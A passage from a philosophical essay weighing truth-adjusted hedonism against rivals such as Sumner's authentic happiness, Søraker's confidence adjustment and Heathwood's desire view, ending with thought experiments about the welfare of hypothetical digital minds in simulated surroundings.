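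Katz suggests that Feldman could have defended the adjustments by treating pleasure as an evaluative reaction to its object, which can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can. Katz thinks this is foreign to the hedonist tradition, but it would at least explain why the object matters. The defence supports the desert-adjusted theory better than the truth-adjusted one, though, because a correct reaction in this sense is pleasure in something that merits it. If a man gloats over his rival's bankruptcy and the rival is bankrupt, the truth-adjusted rule counts his pleasure in full, even though he may be reacting badly.

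### Berkovski's dilemma

Berkovski argues that a truth-adjusted hedonist faces a problem however they understand pleasure. Suppose first that pleasure is a mental state. The adjusted rule then makes welfare also depend on facts outside the mind, so pleasure is no longer the only thing that determines how well someone's life goes.

He separates this from a weaker objection, that the value of a pleasure can't depend on anything external to it. A truth-adjusted hedonist can answer the weaker objection by distinguishing a pleasure's own value from what it contributes to a life. The businessman's pleasure may be exactly as good, as a pleasure, as his counterpart's and still contribute less to his welfare. But this doesn't solve the main problem, because the contribution still varies with a fact about his wife.

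Berkovski uses an example from Shelly Kagan to explain why this introduces a second source of value. The pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation gets some of its value from the value of the Proclamation. The comparison is imperfect, because the pen's value depends on the Proclamation's importance, while the object of a true pleasure need not be good or important. A truth-adjusted hedonist can count the gloating man's pleasure in full without thinking that his rival's bankruptcy is a good thing. The score goes up because the pleasure matches the facts. That may be enough for Berkovski's purposes, since the match is not a mental state either.

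The alternative is to say that pleasure includes its object, as Feldman proposes. Berkovski takes this to mean that a pleasure is a complex of a mental state and a state of affairs in the world. The hedonist can then say that the two businessmen have different pleasures, and that welfare supervenes on pleasure after all. Berkovski replies that this is not what anyone has meant by "pleasure". We could use "desk" for a desk together with the phone on it, but this would not show that the phone had been part of the desk all along. It would also be odd if Federer's victory at Wimbledon were literally part of the pleasure a tennis fan takes in it.

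It is also unclear which state of affairs the complex should include. If it includes the one the businessman has in mind, his wife's love, then his complex matches his counterpart's and the two men are equally well off. If it includes the one that causes his pleasure, his wife's pretence, then the two complexes differ. But his wife really is pretending, so his pleasure now has an object that obtains, and the theory has no reason to discount it for falsehood.

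Serena Olsaretti also doubts that Feldman can assume that attitudinal pleasure is what matters. She argues that his defence of it as the chief good is either implausible or crucially incomplete. She discusses Peter de Marneffe's example of a creature that can't enjoy anything but approves of the experiences in its life. De Marneffe objects that, on Feldman's theory, these experiences don't make its life go better. Olsaretti thinks Feldman would reply that the creature is pleased about its experiences, so its life can be good. If he did, his theory would imply that a life without any enjoyment can be high in welfare, which is hard to recognise as hedonism even before we adjust for truth.

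Berkovski admits that the complaint about the meaning of "pleasure" isn't conclusive, because a hedonist can defend the new meaning as useful. He also argues that even if pleasure includes its object, a truth-adjusted hedonist must explain why an actual object raises a person's welfare more than a non-actual one. The actual object doesn't produce more pleasure, since the attitudes are equally intense. The hedonist must therefore appeal to something other than pleasure, which is Moore's objection again.

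Berkovski concludes that the adjusted theories are indistinguishable from some theories that reject hedonism. His example is Aristotle, who denied that pleasure is the only good. Berkovski reconstructs a rule from the *Nicomachean Ethics* that multiplies the intensity of a pleasure by a number for the worth of the activity it accompanies. The number is above 1 for good activities, between 0 and 1 for neutral ones, and negative for bad ones, so a torturer's pleasure makes his life worse. This rule has the same form as Feldman's desert-adjusted theory, and Berkovski thinks the disagreement between Aristotle and Feldman is merely verbal.

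This is convincing for virtue because Aristotle holds that virtuous people can't fail to enjoy acting virtuously. If so, virtue never occurs without pleasure, and we can't compare what the two theories imply about virtue on its own. But truth often occurs without pleasure. Suppose two astronomers each have a theory about a distant galaxy. One is right and the other is wrong, and neither takes any pleasure in their theory. Someone who thinks knowledge is good in itself should say the astronomer who is right is better off in this respect. A truth-adjusted hedonist will say they are equally well off, so there is a real disagreement between the two views.

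### Truth as a condition

The best defence of truth-adjusted hedonism against Moore seems to be that truth affects how much a pleasure is worth but has no value by itself. An Olympic medal is an honour only if the winner didn't cheat, but nobody is honoured just for not cheating. In the same way, a truth-adjusted hedonist can say that truth is a condition of a pleasure's full value without being a second good.

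This blocks Moore's inference that the additional factor must be good in itself. But Moore had a further argument, about beauty. He pointed out that even if contemplating a beautiful thing without enjoying it has no value, the value of enjoying beauty need not lie entirely in the enjoyment. It may belong to the whole state, which includes both the contemplation and the enjoyment. Likewise, the truth about the galaxy may be worthless when no one takes pleasure in it, and the good thing may be the pleasure together with its truth. The basic bearers of value would then be conjunctions after all.

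The table shows how the scores depend on n. It gives what a pleasure of 8 units contributes to welfare when its object obtains and when it does not, and the last row is for someone who feels no pleasure.

| Case | Object obtains | Object does not obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure of 8, n = 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Pleasure of 8, n = 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Pleasure of 8, n = 0 | 8 | 0 |
| No pleasure, any n | 0 | 0 |

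When n is 0, false pleasure and unenjoyed truth are both worth nothing. The scores are then no reason to call pleasure the good and truth the condition. Someone could equally say that being right about things is the only good, and that it benefits us in proportion to the pleasure we take in it. When n is above 0, false pleasure is worth something but unenjoyed truth is still worth nothing. Truth-adjusted hedonists can cite this difference as evidence that pleasure has the more basic role.

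Olsaretti likewise separates adjusted theories that give every pleasure some value from those that give value only to pleasures with the approved feature. Overall, she concludes that Feldman is only partly right that hedonists can answer their critics and remain pure hedonists. Berkovski asks whether a man's enjoyment of torturing cats has some value apart from its object. If it does, then with enough torture he could be better off than a generous person. Berkovski can't tell how Feldman would answer. In the truth-adjusted theory, false pleasures clearly do have some value apart from their objects, because every episode of pleasure is good in itself.

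The theory is closest to hedonism when n is large. If n is 0.5, a true pleasure would keep half its value if it were false, and if n is 0.1, it would keep only a tenth. But a mild discount does little to satisfy readers who reject the experience machine. For the theory to rank a life outside the machine with 100 units of true pleasure above a life inside it with 300 units of false pleasure, n has to be below 1/3, which makes more than two-thirds of a true pleasure's value depend on its being true. It is then hard to maintain that pleasure is the only source of value and that truth merely affects the amount.

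Cheating matters to the value of a medal because the medal honours what the winner did, and a cheat didn't do it. The truth-adjusted hedonist has not yet given a similar explanation of why truth matters to the value of a pleasure. If the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for us, then truth is a second good alongside pleasure.

Michael Zimmerman suggests that hedonists can avoid adjusting welfare by distinguishing what is good for a person from what is good ethically. On this view, a wicked person's pleasure is good for him, though it may be ethically unfitting that he has it. Zimmerman thinks Mill's claim that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied may be true of ethical value, but he doubts that it is true of welfare. He uses Feldman's crib test, in which we ask what kind of life we would want for a newborn out of love. Zimmerman asks why love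 for Socrates would lead us to prefer that he live wisely and discontentedly. He suspects that those who do prefer it are moved by something other than love.

A hedonist could also say that the deceived businessman's life is worse in some way but not worse for him. This seems less persuasive than it does for Socrates. Nozick's example of deception was about what we would want for our own children, and parents who hope their children's friends aren't laughing at the children behind their backs seem to be thinking of the children's good. But parents also expect deceptions to come out and cause misery, so their hopes may not show much about deceptions that never come out.

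### What depends on the label

A theory of welfare could be correct whether or not it is a form of hedonism, but the classification is still worth discussing because some arguments for hedonism work only if welfare supervenes on mental states. Truth-adjusted hedonists can't use those arguments, however they define their view.

Bramble bases his defence of hedonism on the experience requirement, which says that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects what their experiences are like. He argues that if things could benefit us without affecting our experiences, they could do so after we are dead, and that nothing can benefit or harm us then. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson became famous after their deaths, but their lives seem no less unfortunate because of it.

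Truth-adjusted hedonists have to reject the experience requirement, since they think undetected deception makes a person worse off. They also have to accept that events after a person's death can affect their welfare. If the granddaughter drops out of medical school after her grandmother dies, the grandmother's last pleasures turn out to have been worth less. But truth-adjusted hedonists can still explain Bramble's examples. Suppose van Gogh took 5 units of pleasure in the thought that people would someday admire his paintings. If n is 0.1, this pleasure was worth 5 because people did come to admire them, and it would have been worth 0.5 otherwise. So his fame benefited him by 4.5 units, which is very little compared with years of loneliness and despair.

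Bramble acknowledges that posthumous events might benefit people only slightly, but can't think of a principled reason for this. The truth-adjusted rule provides one. An event after someone's death can't add more to their welfare than the rule would otherwise have discounted from the pleasure they took in the prospect of it, so it adds nothing if they took no such pleasure.

Bramble thinks that Feldman's theory violates the experience requirement even without the truth adjustment. If a person can be pleased about something without feeling anything, like the anaesthetised motorcyclist, then their pleasures can change while their experiences stay the same. Feldman could avoid this by accepting Mason's suggestion that taking pleasure in something has a feel of its own. But this would help only the unadjusted theory, because the businessman and his counterpart would still have the same experiences,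 and the truth-adjusted hedonist would still say that one of them is worse off.

Silvio's undetected cancer provides another argument for hedonism, and truth-adjusted hedonists can use only part of it. If Silvio never thinks about his health, they can agree that the tumours do not affect his welfare. If he sometimes takes pleasure in being healthy, they must say that this pleasure is worth less because of the tumours, even though he never finds out about them.

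It is also harder for a truth-adjusted hedonist to claim simplicity. On what Nelson (2020) calls basic prudential hedonism, the welfare in a life is just its pleasure minus its pain. The truth-adjusted hedonist needs the facts and a value for n as well. Berkovski argues that, of two competing theories, we should prefer the one that names fewer distinct factors. By this standard, truth-adjusted hedonism is worse than basic hedonism, though it is still simpler than a theory with a long list of goods.

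Other arguments for hedonism don't depend on the claim that well-being supervenes on mental states. One is that success, knowledge and friendship seem to do nothing for a person who takes no pleasure in anything. If a woman wins a Nobel Prize, has loyal friends and understands the universe, but is never pleased about any of it, many people would hesitate to say that her life is going well for her. Truth-adjusted hedonists agree, since they think truth only changes how much a pleasure is worth. The argument supports them against people who think that knowledge or love is good for us whether or not we enjoy it, but not against basic hedonists, who can say the same thing about the prizewinner.

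## Why adjust for truth rather than information, confidence or satisfied desire

The deceived businessman has false pleasures, but he is also badly informed about his circumstances, lacks knowledge he thinks he has, and does not have what he wants. Any of these could explain why people judge his life to be worse. A hedonist who discounts his pleasure for its falsehood only because this gives the right result about him could as easily have picked one of the others. A defence of truth adjustment needs a reason for caring about truth that doesn't depend on his case, and examples in which adjusting for truth gives a different result from adjusting for information, knowledge or satisfied desire.

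### Pleasure as a response that can be mistaken

The most promising reason builds on Katz's suggestion that pleasure is an evaluative response to its object. Fear is a helpful model. A walker who jumps back from a coiled rope because she thinks it is a snake is really afraid, but her fear is mistaken because the rope is harmless. Philosophers who write about fitting attitudes hold that fear fits only what is dangerous, much as belief fits only what is true. Perhaps being pleased that something is so is a way of responding to it as a good thing that has happened. The businessman's pleasure would then be mistaken because the good thing has not happened.

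But fear of a real snake can also be mistaken, if the snake is harmless, just as the gloating man's pleasure in his rival's bankruptcy was true but unfitting. Franz Brentano, the nineteenth-century philosopher who did most to develop the idea of correct emotion, was concerned with this kind of mistake. He held that love and hate, like judgments, can be correct or incorrect, and that a thing is good if it is correct to love it. A love may be correct in his sense even if its object does not exist, since it can be correct to love knowledge without having any.

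An older view of correct pleasure has the same limitation. According to Berkovski, Aristotle compared pleasure with our sense of sweetness and cold. A room may feel cold to someone with a fever without being cold, and a depraved activity may please a depraved person without being truly pleasant. To find out what is truly pleasant, we should look at what pleases a good person. The businessman's pleasure passes this test, since a good man with every reason to think his wife loved him would be pleased too.

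David Gallop defended such pleasures in 1960, in a passage that Heyns quotes. He argued that pleasure in false news does a person no discredit if it would be an appropriate reaction were the news true, and that having no reaction would be strange. A truth-adjusted hedonist can agree. An accountant who correctly adds up a column of wrong figures has done nothing wrong, but her total is still wrong. Similarly, the businessman may not be to blame for his pleasure, but a truth-adjusted hedonist can still discount its value because he takes it in something false.

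Trivial truths are a harder problem for the theory of fit. Heyns mentions John Rawls's example of an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. If he counts accurately, his pleasures are true. An eighteenth-century chemist might have spent his career delighted by the theory that burning things give off phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. If the chemist took 400 units of pleasure in the truth of his theory, a discount factor (n) of 0.1 reduces them to 40, so the grass-counter does better with only 50.

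Many hedonists would not mind this result, since they don't rank pastimes. But someone who defends the discount by appealing to fit will find it harder to accept. If pleasure is an evaluation, great delight in counting grass seems mistaken, just as terror of a harmless snake is. The grass-counter's pleasure should then get a discount too. That requires ranking objects by how much they deserve to please us, which is a different proposal from adjusting for truth.

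The truth-adjusted hedonist could reply that there is no correct amount of delight to take in grass, so a pleasure can be mistaken only by being about something that is not so. But then it is hard to see what mistake the pleasure involves beyond the false belief. The man who is pleased that his wife loves him believes that she does and likes it. His belief is false, but on this reply his liking cannot be incorrect, although the theory of fit was supposed to show how the pleasure itself could be mistaken.

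### Why a mistaken pleasure should be worth less to its owner

Even if false pleasures are mistaken, it doesn't follow that they are worth less to the people who have them. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged banknote and spends it the next day is no worse off. Someone who is wrong about how many moons Saturn has holds a defective belief, but few people would call this a misfortune. The truth-adjusted hedonist therefore needs a further principle, that responding correctly to things is better for a person than responding incorrectly.

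The two mothers, one bereaved and one mistaken, had anguish of the same raw amount, 200. Only the bereaved mother's anguish fits her situation. If correct responses are better for people, then, surprisingly, the same anguish should be less bad for the bereaved mother than for the mistaken one.

This partly helps truth-adjusted hedonists, who had trouble explaining why false pleasures should be discounted and false pains should not. They can now say that a mistaken response is always worse for its owner than a correct one of the same strength, so the mistaken mother's anguish counts in full. But it follows that the bereaved mother's anguish counts for less than 200, perhaps 150 or 100. This is hard to believe, since nobody would comfort her by pointing out that her grief was accurate. A theory of fit also conflicts with Mathison's judgment about Romeo, just as a discount on false pains does.

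If we restrict the principle to pleasures, it becomes the claim that correct pleasures benefit people more than incorrect ones, which is just the truth-adjusted rule. The appeal to fit gives the rule some independent support only if it also applies to other attitudes, and it gives the wrong result for grief.

### Pleasures that are true by luck

Suppose a woman who entered the experience machine as an adult is pleased that her brother has had a daughter. The machine gave her the experience of hearing the news because a niece seemed likely to please her. By coincidence, her brother outside the machine has just had a daughter. What she is pleased about is true, so if the pleasure has a raw amount of 8, it is worth 8. If the baby had been a boy, the pleasure would have been worth 0.8.

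The theory of fit supports this result, since a lucky guess is still correct. But the woman is as cut off from her brother as before. If lucky coincidences made all her pleasures on the machine true, the truth-adjusted rule would count them at full value. Someone who refuses to plug in because they want to live in contact with reality would presumably still refuse.

Van Weelden (2017), in *The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value*, credits Jennifer Hawkins with distinguishing two possible lessons of cases of deception. One is that events outside a person's mind affect their welfare whether or not they know about them. The other is that knowledge, a relation between the mind and those events, is valuable. The truth-adjusted rule is closer to the first, but the case of the woman on the machine makes the second look more plausible.

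A hedonist could discount every pleasure taken in something the person does not know to be so. Similarly, Raibley (2010) holds in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* that to do well is to realise one's own values, and that someone who is flourishing fully does this through capacities and traits that dispose them to succeed, not by luck. On this view, pleasure in something that is so for reasons unconnected with the person's belief would be worth less than pleasure in something they know.

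But a knowledge requirement is too strict in ordinary cases. Suppose a football fan reads, correctly, that her team won, but the newspaper printed the result before the match had finished. It seems absurd to cut the value of her evening's pleasure to a tenth because the newspaper was guessing. Or suppose the businessman's wife, having pretended for twenty years, comes to love him. She behaves just as she did before, so his evidence is no better. Under the knowledge rule, his pleasure in her love is worth 0.8 a day both before and after, while under the truth rule it rises to 8. The truth rule seems closer to what most people would say, although people who think love is good in itself would also say that his life has improved.

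A person can be right about many things by luck, without being in contact with any of them. This shows that truth adjustment imperfectly captures the idea behind Nozick's experience machine, but it is not a clear objection to the rule.

### Sumner's informed and autonomous happiness

The three main rivals to truth adjustment differ most clearly over smaller mistakes, so it helps to add a milder case to those of the machine and the businessman. Edwin is pleased to be the best tenor in his choir, but he is the second best. Suppose he takes 8 units of pleasure a day in this, as much as the businessman takes in his wife's love and as much as a woman on the machine takes in having written a great novel. With n at 0.1, each of these pleasures is worth 0.8. The result for Edwin is milder if we divide the object of his pleasure. If 7 of the 8 units are pleasure in being one of the best, which he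 is, his pleasure is worth 7.1.

L. W. Sumner's theory, set out in a 1996 book, avoids a harsh verdict on Edwin without dividing his pleasure. For Sumner, welfare is authentic happiness. Happiness, as Berkovski explains the theory, involves reflecting on your life as a whole and being satisfied with it. It is authentic if you are autonomous and well informed about your life. Nobody is perfectly informed, so Sumner counts only the misinformation that affects how a person judges their own welfare.

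Sumner does not make the test fully precise. On Berkovski's version, a person is sufficiently well informed if they have no false belief such that, had they believed the opposite, they would not have thought their life was going well. The businessman fails, because he would not think his life was going well if he believed that his wife despised him. The novelist on the machine fails for a similar reason. Edwin passes, because hearing about the other tenor would disappoint him but would not change his mind about his whole life.

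One attraction of Sumner's test is that its result depends on what the person cares about. Another man might value his wife's company and not much mind whether she loved him. He would pass the test even if he wrongly believed that she did, whereas the truth-adjusted rule discounts any pleasure he takes in being loved as much as it discounts the businessman's. Edwin would fail the test if he had given up everything for singing and would think his life a failure unless he was the best.

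Testing beliefs one at a time creates a problem, however. Suppose Edwin is slightly wrong about his voice, his savings, his reputation at work and his children's affection for him. Learning the truth about any one of these would not change his view that his life was going well, but learning the truth about all of them would. Each belief passes the test, so he counts as well informed. Silvio, whose undetected cancer never affected how he felt, has the opposite problem. He fails the test because he would surely not have thought his life was going well if he had believed he had cancer.

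Berkovski objects that a condition of this kind does not settle how well off people are when they fail it. We can't ignore their happiness altogether, so we must either adjust it, which returns us to something like the truth-adjusted rule, or admit there is no fact about their welfare. Sumner, as Mathison reads him, adjusts their happiness for the effect full information would have on it. But the businessman's informed verdict on his life might be too harsh. A man who has just learned that his wife despises him may think that nothing in his life was ever any good, and it would be odd to use that judgment to measure a life in which he never learned it.

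The autonomy requirement deals with people who may have all the facts right. Berkovski mentions an enslaved worker, an oppressed wife and an indoctrinated soldier, each of whom may be content with life. The wife may know exactly how her husband treats her and be pleased to serve him. Her pleasures are true, so the truth-adjusted rule counts them in full. Sumner asks how she came to have her values and whether she can reflect on them critically. If she can't, he does not count her satisfaction as authentic.

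Requiring autonomy covers cases that truth adjustment misses, but it may cover too many. In Berkovski's formulation, people are autonomous only if they chose their values through critical self-examination. A farmer who loves his work and his village, and has never questioned either, would not count as autonomous. Berkovski thinks the demand for self-examination points towards a theory on which welfare depends on wisdom and virtue, and that happiness would look like an artificial addition to such a theory.

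Berkovski's main criticism is that Sumner's information and autonomy requirements are both ad hoc. The information test helps us tell which deceptions matter once we have decided that some do, but it gives us no argument against a hedonist who thinks that none do. Berkovski argues that if welfare depends on several factors, there should be an explanation of why they all contribute to it. He finds one in Aristotle, who lists virtue, health, friends and wealth as goods and explains that we need friends and wealth as instruments for acting well. He sees nothing comparable connecting Sumner's happiness, information and autonomy.

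This seems too harsh on Sumner. Raibley quotes him as holding that any theory of welfare must make your well-being depend on your own concerns, the things you care about and regard as mattering. If that is right, we look to people's satisfaction with their lives because it shows whether they are getting what matters to them. The businessman's satisfaction doesn't show this, because the life he is satisfied with is not the one he has. So the same condition explains both the appeal to happiness and the demand for information. The demand for autonomy can be explained in much the same way, since values that someone else has drilled into a person may not be their own concerns.

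Truth-adjusted hedonists can't easily use this explanation. Being satisfied with your life is a judgment about it, so we have an obvious reason to check whether the judgment is about the right life. Taking pleasure in a warm afternoon is not a judgment about anything. Hedonists also count the pleasures of people who never assess their lives, whom Raibley regards as a difficulty for Sumner. An infant, for example, may be delighted without having any view of how its life is going.

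### Søraker's adjustment for confidence

The philosopher Johnny Søraker proposes a way to respect some of our judgments about deception while considering only what is in the person's mind. He multiplies a pleasure by the person's confidence that it corresponds to something real and will last and, for love and friendship, that the other person feels the same. Søraker only sketched the theory, and Heyns, whose thesis he supervised, developed it to assess the value of entirely online friendships.

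We can write the rule as c × I, where I is the raw amount of a pleasure and c is the person's confidence, from 0 to 1. Like Feldman, Søraker starts with attitudinal pleasures, but he adjusts their value for a fact about the person's mind rather than a fact about the world. Two people with the same mental states therefore always have the same welfare, which makes his theory closer to traditional hedonism than Feldman's adjusted theories are.

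It also means that the perfectly deceived businessman's pleasure keeps its full value. He has no doubts, so c is 1 and his pleasure is worth 8 a day, as much as that of a man whose wife loves him. The novelist on the machine has forgotten that she plugged in, so her pleasure is also worth 8, and so is Edwin's if he is sure of his voice. Søraker thinks the trouble with the machine is that we find it hard to be confident about pleasures that don't fit our idea of what is real. This may explain why people refuse to plug in, but it does not apply to someone already inside.

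People can also do worse under this rule by being cautious. Suppose a nervous husband is only half sure that his wife loves him, though she does. If he takes 8 units of pleasure in her love, that pleasure is worth 4, half as much as the deceived man's. Anyone who thinks the deceived man is missing something will find this ranking backwards.

Heyns defends the full marks by questioning what "false" could mean in such a case. He draws on the pragmatists Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought it would simplify our problems to aim for beliefs immune to doubt instead of for "Truth", and William James, who asked what difference a belief's being true would make to anyone's experience. However often the businessman checks his beliefs, they will pass. But his wife and the people who know her secret know that she does not love him. His inability to find out shows only that the deception is thorough. Asking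 James's question assumes that a difference must show up in the businessman's experience, which critics of hedonism deny.

Another of Heyns's arguments is more troubling for truth adjustment. The businessman has a brother who has the same experiences but whose family really does love him. Just before they die, both men begin to suspect that their families have deceived them. Heyns thinks the suspicion would harm them equally. Yet with n at 0.1, if each man loses 8 units of pleasure in being loved, the loss lowers the brother's well-being by 8 and the businessman's by only 0.8, though the pain of suspicion is the same for both. A truth-adjusted hedonist can reply that the brother had more to lose. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that the brother's pleasures were worth more.

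Adjusting for confidence does no better in this example. Heyns says that if the businessman began to see through the deception, his confidence even in his past pleasures would fall, and so would his welfare from them. The same would have to be true of the brother, so a groundless suspicion in the last week would take away much of the worth of forty years of happiness in a loving family. Under the truth-adjusted rule, a later event can sometimes affect what a pleasure was worth, but a change of mind alone can't.

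Heyns himself sees further problems. People can be confident for bad reasons, so he limits the rule to reasonable confidence, which the evidence supports or at least doesn't defeat. To have it, a person should be willing to test their beliefs, but someone who constantly tests a friend's loyalty is likely to lose the friend. Confidence also already affects how pleased we are. It seems incoherent to him that someone could take the same pleasure in a thing whether certain or doubtful of it. If the nervous husband's doubts have already reduced his pleasure from 8 to 5, multiplying by 0.5 brings it down to 2.5, which counts the same doubts twice.

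Adjusting pains for confidence also raises a difficulty, because it implies that parents who are certain their missing child is dead are worse off than parents who only fear it. Heyns cites research suggesting instead that certainty, for example after someone finds remains, has a large and lasting benefit, perhaps because a little hope prevents people from adapting to their loss. This finding is about the long run, and the anguish of certainty might still be worse while it lasts. But it would be a mistake to assume that uncertainty generally makes suffering less bad.

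Søraker's theory may still be useful as advice, because we can do something about whether we have good reason to trust our friends but not about a deception that leaves no trace. But it fails as a theory of what the businessman lacks, because he has confidence.

### Heathwood and the satisfaction of desire

Many philosophers think that welfare consists in getting what we want, and they usually regard this view as a rival to hedonism. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, argues that the best versions of the two theories are the same. His argument relies on the proposal that a person is intrinsically pleased that p if and only if they want p for its own sake and, at the same time, believe that p.

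The proposal has to account for people who get what they want and don't enjoy it. Heathwood wanted some Froot Loops, a cereal he had loved as a child, but found them far too sweet. He explains that he stopped wanting the taste as soon as he had it, so the desire and the belief never overlapped. He also wants to floss his teeth and knows that he is flossing, but he takes no pleasure in it because he wants to floss only for the sake of his teeth. In another example, his wife unexpectedly starts to massage his shoulders, which he hadn't wanted before but wanted as soon as it began.

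Derek Parfit's example of an addictive drug, which Raibley uses against desire theories, is a harder test. The drug makes you wake each morning with an intense desire for another injection. You always have enough, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. Since you know you are getting the injection, Heathwood's account implies that you are pleased if you want it for its own sake, but Parfit stipulates that you aren't. Heathwood could answer that you want the drug only to avoid the pain of going without, or that Parfit has described something impossible. If neither answer works, you can want something for its own sake and believe you have it without being pleased.

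If Heathwood's account is right, however, each kind of pleasure corresponds to a situation involving a desire. In both true and false pleasures, the person wants something and believes they have it, but in a false pleasure they are wrong. The table shows how much a desire of intensity 8 adds to welfare under a traditional desire theory, Heathwood's theory, and truth-adjusted hedonism with n set to 0.1. It leaves out duration for simplicity.

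| Situation | Traditional desire theory | Heathwood | Truth-adjusted hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has it and believes so | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Lacks it but believes they have it | 0 or less | 8 | 0.8 |
| Has it without believing so | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing n therefore sets how much a desire counts when someone falsely believes it is satisfied. If n is 1, we have Heathwood's theory, in which only the person's beliefs and desires matter. If n is 0, a desire counts only if the person has what they want and believes they have it. Values in between are compromises. No value of n gives the traditional desire theory, because in that theory satisfied desires count even when the person doesn't know they are satisfied.

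Heathwood gives a good reason for leaving such desires out. In another of Parfit's examples, you meet a stranger with what people think is a fatal disease, and you strongly want them to recover. You never meet again, and years later they recover without your knowing. It is implausible that their recovery makes your life better. We can avoid this result by requiring you to believe that your desire is satisfied, while still requiring that it really is. Raibley reports that desire theorists disagree about whether what we want must simply happen, whether we must know that it has happened, or whether believing it is enough. The last two options match hedonists' choice between requiring knowledge and having no such requirement.

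Heathwood prefers the version without a truth requirement. He thinks the deceived life is high in welfare, and that we judge it harshly because it does badly on other scales, such as dignity or achievement. But he says people who disagree can add truth to either theory, and the two will still be the same. He describes the change as increasing the value of true pleasures, whereas Feldman's rule reduces the value of false ones. The two approaches give the same comparisons between pleasures, since counting true pleasures ten times gives the same ratios as counting false ones at a tenth. They differ if the value of pain is not adjusted, because a bonus makes true pleasures more valuable relative to pain and a discount makes false ones less valuable.

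Applied to the three cases, the four theories give the following results.

| Theory | Novelist on the machine | Businessman | Edwin, the second-best tenor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth adjustment, n = 0.1 | A tenth | A tenth | A tenth, or most if we divide the object |
| Sumner | Reduced | Reduced | Full, unless being the best is crucial to him |
| Søraker | Full | Full | Full if he is confident |
| Heathwood, no truth requirement | Full | Full | Full |

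The link with desire gives truth-adjusted hedonists a better rationale than fit does, because it explains why the falsehood should matter to the businessman himself and not just to someone assessing his attitudes. He wanted his wife's love and not merely the belief that she loved him, so he hasn't got what he wanted. The link also deals with trivial truths, because an object's importance depends on how much the person wants it. The grass-counter wants to know how many blades there are, and he finds out.

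This rationale also creates a problem for hedonists, since it suggests that pleasure is good because it involves getting what one wants, whereas they hold that pleasure is good in itself. Broi (2026), in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, examines a related problem. If pleasure essentially involves wanting or some similar attitude, its value would seem to depend on that attitude, so it would not be intrinsic. He notes that people can resist the existing form of the argument by rejecting attitudinal theories of pleasure, but a hedonist who relies on Heathwood's account cannot give that reply.

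The rationale also restores the discount on false pains. The mistaken mother wants her children to be alive, and they are, so her anguish should be less bad for her than the bereaved mother's. A hedonist who explains the businessman's loss by his unsatisfied desire must either accept this result, which Mathison rejects, or show why desire matters differently in the two cases.

If the businessman did not get what he wanted, it is unclear why his pleasure should be worth anything. A factor of 0 would suit this explanation best, but it would face Sumner's objection about comforting fantasies. To keep n above 0, a hedonist has to hold that thinking you have what you want is somewhat good for you even when you are wrong. This is reasonable, but it means that the value of a false pleasure must come from the pleasure, while the explanation of the discount comes from the desire.

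## Designed minds in false or simulated surroundings

The businessman's family could deceive him only about the parts of his life they controlled. Someone who built a mind from scratch could choose what it believes, what pleases it and what kind of world it lives in. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could feel pleasure. If a computer could, the truth-adjusted rule would apply to it as it does to anyone else.

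Three hypothetical digital minds each get 10 units of pleasure a day. Stella's makers gave her a belief that millions of people adore her, which she can't give up, and she takes pleasure in being adored. Flora has spent her whole life in a simulated world, where she takes pleasure in growing roses. Otto took pleasure in tending a real garden with a robot body until one night his makers connected him to a simulation of it without telling him, and he has gone on gardening there with the same pleasure. With a discount factor (n) of 0.1, each mind's daily pleasure is worth 10 if what it takes pleasure in is true and 1 if it is false.

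### Stella's admirers

Nobody adores Stella, so her pleasure is worth 1 a day. As with the man on the stairs, redescribing the pleasure would leave out what delights her.

It might be easy to make something like Stella. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, AI systems that combine a language model with written records of their observations, plans and goals. They suggest that such an agent believes something when a sentence stating it is in its memory. If so, its makers could get it to believe that millions of people adore it just by adding a sentence saying so there.

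But the sentence amounts to a belief only if it affects what the agent thinks and does. Suppose an agent has this sentence in memory but never expects a letter from an admirer or wonders what its public would like to hear. It is doubtful that this agent believes it is adored. On Feldman's view, people can be pleased only about things they believe, so the agent's pleasure would have to be about something else, and there might be no reason to discount it.

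If Stella does believe it, her makers could raise her welfare without changing her, by building several million simple minds that adore her. Her pleasure would then be true, and its worth would rise from 1 to 10 a day. Truth-adjusted hedonists already accept something similar about the businessman, who benefits if his wife secretly comes to love him. It is harder to believe that Stella would benefit greatly from the creation of admirers she will never meet.

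### What Flora means by "roses"

Flora is pleased that her roses are in bloom. The value of her pleasure depends on what her thoughts refer to. It is worth 10 if she is thinking about the things she has watered and pruned all her life, which are in bloom, but 1 if she is thinking about plants of the kind that grow outside the computer, because she has none.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this question about brains in a vat in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* describes his version of the case, in which supercomputers stimulate brains that have always been in the vat, and the whole arrangement came about by chance. Putnam also imagines a Martian who has no trees on his planet, sees a splash of paint, and forms a mental image exactly like our image of a tree. He thinks this is not an image of a tree, because neither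 the Martian nor the paint has had anything to do with trees.

On this view, a thought is about something partly because of a causal connection with it. The brains in the vat have no such connection with trees or brains outside. Putnam inferred that such a brain could not truly think "I am a brain in a vat", because its word "brain" would not refer to the sort of thing it is. He also suggested that its ordinary beliefs might be true, because they would be about processes in the computer. Flora's beliefs about her roses might be true for the same reason.

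David Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion but thinks Putnam's argument for it is inconclusive. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics* (2003), he points out that a causal connection is not always enough for a word to refer to something. Chemists who wrote about phlogiston had plenty of contact with burning things, but "phlogiston" referred to nothing. Flora's word "rose" could also refer to nothing.

The truth-adjusted rule requires only that Flora's thoughts refer to something and that the thing is as she thinks it is. She does not need to know what they refer to. The rule is therefore unaffected by a common worry about Putnam's view, that if he were right we could not know what our own words mean, since we cannot check what causes our thoughts. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that this does not follow from Putnam's view.

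Chalmers starts from what we would say if we made certain discoveries about our own world. His argument has four steps.

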